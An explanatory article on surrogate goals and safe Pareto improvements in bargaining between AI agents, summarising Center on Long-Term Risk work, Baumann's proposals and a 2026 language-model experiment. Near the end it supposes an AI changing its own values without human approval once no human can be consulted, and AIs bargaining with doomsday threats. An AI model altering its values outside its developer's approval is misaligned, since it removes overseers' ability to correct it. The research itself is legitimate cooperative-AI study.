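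The changes of objectives described earlier avoid part of this problem. In the Demand Game, the representatives dislike the harmless clash as much as war, so they are no more willing to risk it. But the countries know the clash is harmless, which may affect whom they appoint. Suppose one country's commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. In the armed game, the other country's commission would average 0.75 whether it always demanded the desert or used any other mix of the armed actions. After the change of objectives, it would average 1.75 if it always demanded the desert, but only 1 if it did so a quarter of the time. Each country would therefore like to appoint a bolder commission. If both appointed commissions that always demanded the desert, they would always clash and get 1 each, so the bolder demands would do no harm on average, unlike in Chicken.

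A player who foresees this problem can refuse a safe improvement unless the other player's demands meet some condition. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two possible conditions. Under participation independence, a player must demand what it would have demanded if the other player had refused the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it must demand what it would have demanded if it had known about the refusal before choosing its demands. For example, an AI might demand 60% of a resource whether or not its opponent takes part, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the opponent wouldn't. This AI satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

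Participation independence means a player can't weaken its bargaining position by agreeing. In the simultaneous setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues study, this condition and their assumptions about beliefs are enough to make each player prefer a safe improvement. But the condition doesn't prevent the loss in Chicken. Two players who have committed to daring because they expect a fallback would dare whether or not the other took part, so both satisfy the condition and get 1 each.

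Foreknowledge independence would prevent this loss. If the players dared only as often as they would have without a fallback, they would crash about 3% of the time, and the fallback would raise their average payoff from 2.67 to 2.94. Each would still be tempted to cheat, because always daring against an opponent who complied would yield 4.33. But if the opponent withheld the fallback from a player who cheated, always daring would yield only 2.67, less than the 2.94 from complying.

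The condition also protects players who can't use the fallback. Suppose player 1 always dares because it expects a fallback, but player 2 can't provide one and dares only 17% of the time. The chance of a crash rises from about 3% to 17%, and player 2's average payoff falls from 2.67 to −0.67. The Center on Long-Term Risk says the precise argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear than the one for participation independence. But at least in Chicken, the players need the stronger condition to keep the benefit of the fallback.

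It is also the harder condition to check, because player 2 would have to know what player 1 would have demanded if it had held different beliefs when it decided. Player 1 can't show this just by revealing its actual demand. It might be easier to have someone who doesn't know about the fallback set the demands, or to set them before a fallback becomes possible, though other players would still need evidence of when and how the demands were set.

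Neither condition restrains a player who refuses the improvement altogether. Such a player might bargain harder against anyone known to offer fallbacks, believing them less willing to fight. Their opponent can offer the fallback only to those who don't bargain harder because of it, which removes the reward for doing so. But this requires detailed information about how the other player reasons. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that players may instead set their demands using cruder information, such as whether an opponent uses safe improvements at all. A player who makes an offer could then face harder bargaining even if the offer itself gave the other side nothing to exploit.

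The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks AI systems will probably use safe improvements anyway, but it worries that they or their developers might accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, an AI that has irrevocably committed to fight unless it gets 60% of a resource can't accept a fallback later, even one that would leave both sides better off.

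## Surrogate goals: giving an agent a harmless target for threats

Most of the safe improvements described so far need both players to take part, but a player who expects threats can try changing its objective on its own. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann proposed that an agent adopt a surrogate goal, which means coming to care about something of no real importance so that others threaten that thing instead of what the agent or its principal values.

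In his example, Alice wants money but cares more about survival, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She adds to her objective a strong wish that nobody create a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. If she refuses to pay and he carries out this threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

Alice may still pay, because the sphere would be a disaster under her new objective. A surrogate goal removes the harm when extortionists carry out their threats, but it doesn't prevent extortion or stop them from growing richer. Baumann was mainly concerned with that harm because he was looking for ways to prevent suffering on a very large scale.

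### What a surrogate is worth

Suppose a shop owner lets an AI agent deal with a rival firm. The rival demands $20,000 and threatens a smear campaign that would cost the rival $10,000 and the owner $100,000. Paying is better if the rival is more than 20% likely to carry out the threat. The agent estimates this chance from the evidence it has, and it pays 60% of the time. When it refuses, the rival goes ahead 15% of the time, so the rival carries out 6% of all its threats.

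The owner now makes the agent care about one more thing, which is whether the rival burns $10,000 of its own money. The agent must mind this exactly as much as it minds the smear campaign. (The money-burning surrogate comes from Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, who tested it on language models.)

| Average per threat | Rival threatens a smear campaign | Rival threatens to burn money |
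|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays** | 60% | 60% |
| **Rival carries out the threat** | 6% | 6% |
| **Owner's loss from paying** | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| **Owner's loss from threats carried out** | $6,000 | $0 |
| **Owner's total loss** | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| **Total loss by the agent's adopted objective** | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| **Rival's gain** | $11,400 | $11,400 |

The agent still pays whenever it thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to carry out its threat, because its adopted objective values both outcomes at −$100,000. The rival has the same reasons as before to carry out a threat or back down, since carrying out either threat costs it $10,000. The owner gains only in the 6% of cases in which the rival burns its money and she loses nothing.

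A surrogate is worth more to an owner whose agent refuses threats more often than it should. If the agent never paid and the rival carried out half its threats, a surrogate would reduce the owner's average loss from $50,000 to zero.

A surrogate goal can deflect a threatened harm only if the other side chose that harm because the target dislikes it. The owner can't use one to deflect the demand for $20,000, because the rival wants the money for its own sake.

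The Center on Long-Term Risk classifies surrogate goals as approximately safe Pareto improvements. If the agent responds equally to both kinds of threat, the rival loses nothing by choosing the harmless one, and neither side has a reason to change its demands. Both countries in the Demand Game did something similar by sending leaders instead of armies.

### Choosing a surrogate that works

An agent that hates burning money might waste its owner's resources on preventing it, for example by campaigning for a ban or trying to stop an artist from burning banknotes. Baumann suggests choosing something that hardly ever comes up outside a threat, like his oddly sized sphere. The surrogate can instead be dormant, so that the agent minds the sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat. The agent then has to tell threats from ordinary offers to trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

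The surrogate should also be separate from what the agent already values. If Alice's surrogate were "prevent murder", Bob could target both it and her original goal with one death threat. Even if the goals were separate, he might threaten both to put more pressure on her, and making her care more about the sphere wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Baumann proposes a surrogate with no upper limit. For example, if Alice minds larger spheres more, Bob can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

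Threats against the surrogate should be about as attractive to the threatener as the original ones. If they're less attractive, the threatener will ignore the surrogate, or may punish the target for adopting it. The punishment would harm the original goal, because that is all the target cares about when it decides whether to adopt a surrogate. If they're more attractive, the target will face more extortion. Their relative attractiveness can also change over time. For example, a new mining technique might make platinum spheres cheap without making murder any easier. Burning money avoids part of this problem, because the agent can match the amount burned to whatever the original threat would have cost.

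The threatener also has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate. If Bob thinks Alice is lying, he will threaten her life as before. Her new objective still includes survival, so she'll respond as she would have before, and the surrogate does no harm. But once she has adopted the surrogate, she has a reason to keep it secret, because nobody can exploit a fear they don't know about. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building an AI system with the surrogate from the start.

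In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that making a surrogate goal credible conflicts with avoiding wasting resources on it. People often infer what an agent values from what it does. Alice looks both ways before crossing the road, which shows that she values her life, but a well-designed surrogate goal never affects her behaviour until somebody threatens it, so others can't infer it in the same way. She could prove her sincerity by spending some money on preventing spheres, but that would leave less for her real goals. An AI wouldn't have to do this if others could inspect its objective.

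Even a credible surrogate may not last. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an agent which now truly hates platinum spheres has the same reason as before to protect what it values, so it may adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, or delete the first so that nobody can use it for threats. Baumann replies that the agent could also come to care about keeping its new objective. He adds that an agent which chooses a policy for all situations in advance, and sticks to it, doesn't need to change its objective. It will take sphere threats seriously if doing so is part of the best policy for its original goal.

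Using surrogates becomes harder when several people value the same thing. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate. A threat to make Alice's sphere now puts pressure on Alice alone, while a death threat puts pressure on the whole family, so Bob may prefer the death threat. The family would need to share a surrogate, but people with different goals would need different ones, so that they aren't pressured by threats meant for somebody else. Baumann doesn't know how a large number of agents could coordinate their choices.

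Baumann also considers a surrogate that would be good by the agent's original objective. The owner's agent might hate the rival giving $10,000 to a hospital she supports, so that each threat the rival carried out would help the hospital. He thinks this version would be especially easy to get wrong. Unless the surrogate was dormant, the agent would oppose donations that the owner wanted.

### When the threatener has private information

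If the owner knew exactly what each threat was worth to the rival, she could make the surrogate the better target with a tiny concession. But she usually doesn't know, since the rival may have private information about its costs or the legal risk of threatening a smear campaign.

Suppose that, if the agent responds equally to both threats, a rival values the smear threat at anywhere from $4,000 less to $4,000 more than the money-burning threat. Every value is equally likely, and only the rival knows the true one. Half of all rivals will then stay with the smear threat. The owner can get more of them to switch by having her agent pay more often when a rival threatens to burn money. Each increase of 5 percentage points in the probability of paying costs her $1,000 per such threat and is worth about $1,000 to the rival.

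| How often the agent pays under a money-burning threat | Rivals that switch to it | Owner's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | $15,000 |
| 65% | 62.5% | $14,875 |
| 70% | 75% | $15,000 |
| 80% | 100% | $16,000 |

Her best choice is to pay 65% of the time and accept that more than a third of rivals will still threaten smear campaigns. Deflecting every threat would cost her more than offering no extra concession, although either would cost less than the $18,000 she loses without a surrogate. If the harm from ordinary threats averaged $12,000 instead of $6,000, paying 80% of the time would be best. So a principal who mainly fears the worst outcomes should offer more to deflect them. Easier concessions may also attract rivals who wouldn't otherwise have made any threat, a cost the table leaves out.

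The Center on Long-Term Risk expresses such concessions as a ratio of costs. With a ratio of 1.2, for instance, the agent would respond to a threat to burn $10,000 as it would to an equally credible threat of a smear campaign costing $12,000. The extra 20% also makes up for a rival's slight doubt that the agent cares about the surrogate.

The owner could instead make her agent less willing to pay under ordinary threats, an option Oesterheld and colleagues mention. This may backfire if the threatener ignores the surrogate, perhaps through incompetence, because the agent would then respond to a real threat in a way the owner wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

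### Whether the surrogate makes the target tougher

So far, the owner has used the same agent with and without the surrogate. But once threats are harmless to her, she may want an agent that never pays. Suppose the rival would have carried out 70% of the threats that the first agent pays to avoid. If the agent never paid, the rival would then carry out a threat 48% of the time. The table gives average payoffs in thousands of dollars, with the owner's first.

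| | Agent that pays 60% of the time | Agent that never pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival threatens a smear campaign** | −18, 11.4 | −48, −4.8 |
| **Rival threatens to burn money** | −12, 11.4 | 0, −4.8 |

If the rival only threatens to burn money, the owner does best with an agent that never pays. A rival that foresees this has no reason to go along with the surrogate. It would do better to commit to smear campaigns before the owner chooses her agent, because she would then want an agent that sometimes pays. But if each side believes it has committed first, as in a commitment race, the rival runs smear campaigns against an agent that never pays, and both sides do worse than they would have without a surrogate.

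The owner doesn't have to plan this. If many shops use such agents and most rivals threaten only to burn money, shops whose agents happen to refuse more often will do better, and others may copy them or go out of business. Harmless threats would then stop working.

One answer is for the owner to accept foreknowledge independence, the condition discussed earlier. Her agent would then pay as often as it would if smear campaigns were the only possible threat. If rivals can tell which shops keep to this condition, they can use harmless threats against those shops and smear campaigns against the rest, so keeping to it becomes an advantage. As before, the difficulty is proving to rivals that a shop keeps to the condition.

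Oesterheld agrees that the problem is real. In a remark that the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, he imagines that in 20 years he will instruct an AI to manage his resources. It would be a problem if knowing that he would use surrogate goals then changed the decisions he made before that, including how he trained his AI systems.

The problem is smaller when the agent with the surrogate makes all the later decisions. An AI that changes its own objective will choose its bargaining strategy to serve the new objective, so it has no reason to treat surrogate threats lightly. People can get a similar effect by hiring lawyers and paying them according to how well they achieve the adopted objectives. A client might beg her lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have a financial reason to ignore her. She could still look for a more aggressive lawyer, though this would be harder if she had to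 use her usual one.

This is why Oesterheld holds that an agent should adopt its surrogate goal before it decides on any other commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal will mind the new threats when it decides how firmly to resist them. If the bargaining strategy is chosen first, that decision falls to someone who will lose nothing from those threats and so can be reckless.

He has also identified what he calls a gap in the justification for surrogate goals. In the table, adding a surrogate improves the result for either agent if the rival goes along with it, but that doesn't prove that the owner should keep the first agent and add a surrogate to it. If rivals could see in advance that her agent would never pay, they might stop threatening her, which would be better for her than losing $12,000 each time. One possible response is to decide on the surrogate first and choose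 between bargaining strategies later.

Some people doubt the idea because humans don't seem to use surrogate goals. People may have less use for them because they find it hard to prove what they care about or to commit themselves. There are also partial precedents. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, in which Plains warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. It cautions that these practices differ from surrogate goals in important ways.

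### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and their co-authors published what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. When a language model was advising a user, they wanted it to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an ordinary threat of the same cost.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its online directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn as much money as the rumours would cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to recommend giving in or refusing, and the researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario.

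In early tests, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and to ignore silly or empty ones.

They compared four methods of adding the surrogate goal:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat $1,000 burned like $1,000 spent on harming the user.
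- **Fine-tuning** trained the model on examples in which the answer to a surrogate threat was one that a model had given to the matching ordinary threat.
- **Three-step scaffolding** used a program to call the model up to three times. The first call checked for a surrogate threat. If there was one, the second rewrote it as an ordinary threat. The last call answered the rewritten text without seeing any mention of surrogate goals.
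- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator** was the same, except that the researchers trained a model specifically for the rewriting step.

In the scaffolding method, the model that answers doesn't care about burned money. If the first two steps work perfectly, it responds to surrogate threats as it does to ordinary ones because it receives only ordinary ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes the more general point that an agent can get the benefit of a surrogate goal by making the concessions that goal would lead it to make, without broadly changing its preferences.

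The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all old by 2026 standards. The researchers could fine-tune only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. Training it on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

The main measure compared the model's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change with its probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before the change. The researchers squared the difference in each scenario and averaged the results. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. The researchers also corrected for sampling noise. With 20 answers each, two identical models that give in half the time would have an average squared difference of 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 points. After the correction, the expected value for identical models is zero,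 though individual estimates can be negative.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in decisions about burning money when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple prompt, model answers directly** | Much worse | Over 10 points |
| **Simple prompt, model reasons first** | Much worse | Just over 5 points |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9 points |
| **Three-step scaffolding** | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

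The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios in which banknotes might burn by accident or be burned on purpose, for example by a performance artist. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a change of more than 10 points unacceptable for most purposes.

Fine-tuning and scaffolding also left the models' responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt changed them noticeably. Neither fine-tuning nor scaffolding generally made models more likely to give in to pointless threats. The simple prompt's effects varied by model.

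The researchers then looked for side effects on unrelated tasks. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but didn't hurt GPT-4's scores. The prompt also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness, and made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality. When models did answer, their opinions hardly changed under any method.

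The researchers favour three-step scaffolding because it matches the responses well and has the fewest side effects. Its ranking against fine-tuning is less certain. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model refused to rewrite so many threats that scaffolding gave results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

The experiment tested whether a model can treat two threats alike, which is only one condition for a surrogate goal to work. No threatener took part, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to targeting it. Each surrogate threat also had an obvious ordinary counterpart, and the model could only give in or refuse. If a business could also respond to negative advertising with positive advertising of its own, it isn't clear what the matching response to burned money would be. The researchers suggest that later work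 could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses surrogate goals alongside simulated conflict in its 2026 research agenda. In simulated conflict, two AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

A less ambitious version rules out only the worst weapons. Suppose two AIs are negotiating over what values to give a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep these demands but agree that, if they clash, each will try to seize control without using such a device. They would still fight, but both would be better off than if the device were used. Unlike a surrogate goal, this works only if both sides agree to it.

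A developer's rules could also rule out such arrangements by accident. In another example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a developer forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could allow an exception for surrogate goals when it's impossible to consult a human. The Center expects this to add very little risk, though the AI would have to judge correctly when the exception applied.

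A developer can also wait too long to give an AI a surrogate goal. If surrogate goals work only when an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, the AI may already have made those commitments. Even if a surrogate goal would still work, a conflict may start before anyone has put it in place.

The agenda proposes tests for finding these mistakes in current models. Some would check whether a model overlooks a safe Pareto improvement that would clearly help, or recommends commitments that rule out such improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment. Others would check whether it understands the concept, reasons correctly about other parties' incentives, knows which questions experts still dispute, and looks for relevant information before a high-stakes decision. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between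 AI agents that delegate to other agents. It also wants to test whether models do better after reading material about safe Pareto improvements.

Such failures may occur in only a small fraction of negotiations, and results from current models may not apply to later ones. Training models to avoid the failures could also have side effects, such as making them delay commitments that would have helped. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk wants to focus on clear errors of reasoning rather than on how models bargain in general.

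It also hopes to delegate some of the open theoretical questions to AI systems. In its experience, current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. It is building a benchmark to track their progress and plans to keep the benchmark internal by default, because training on it might improve models' conceptual reasoning more generally.
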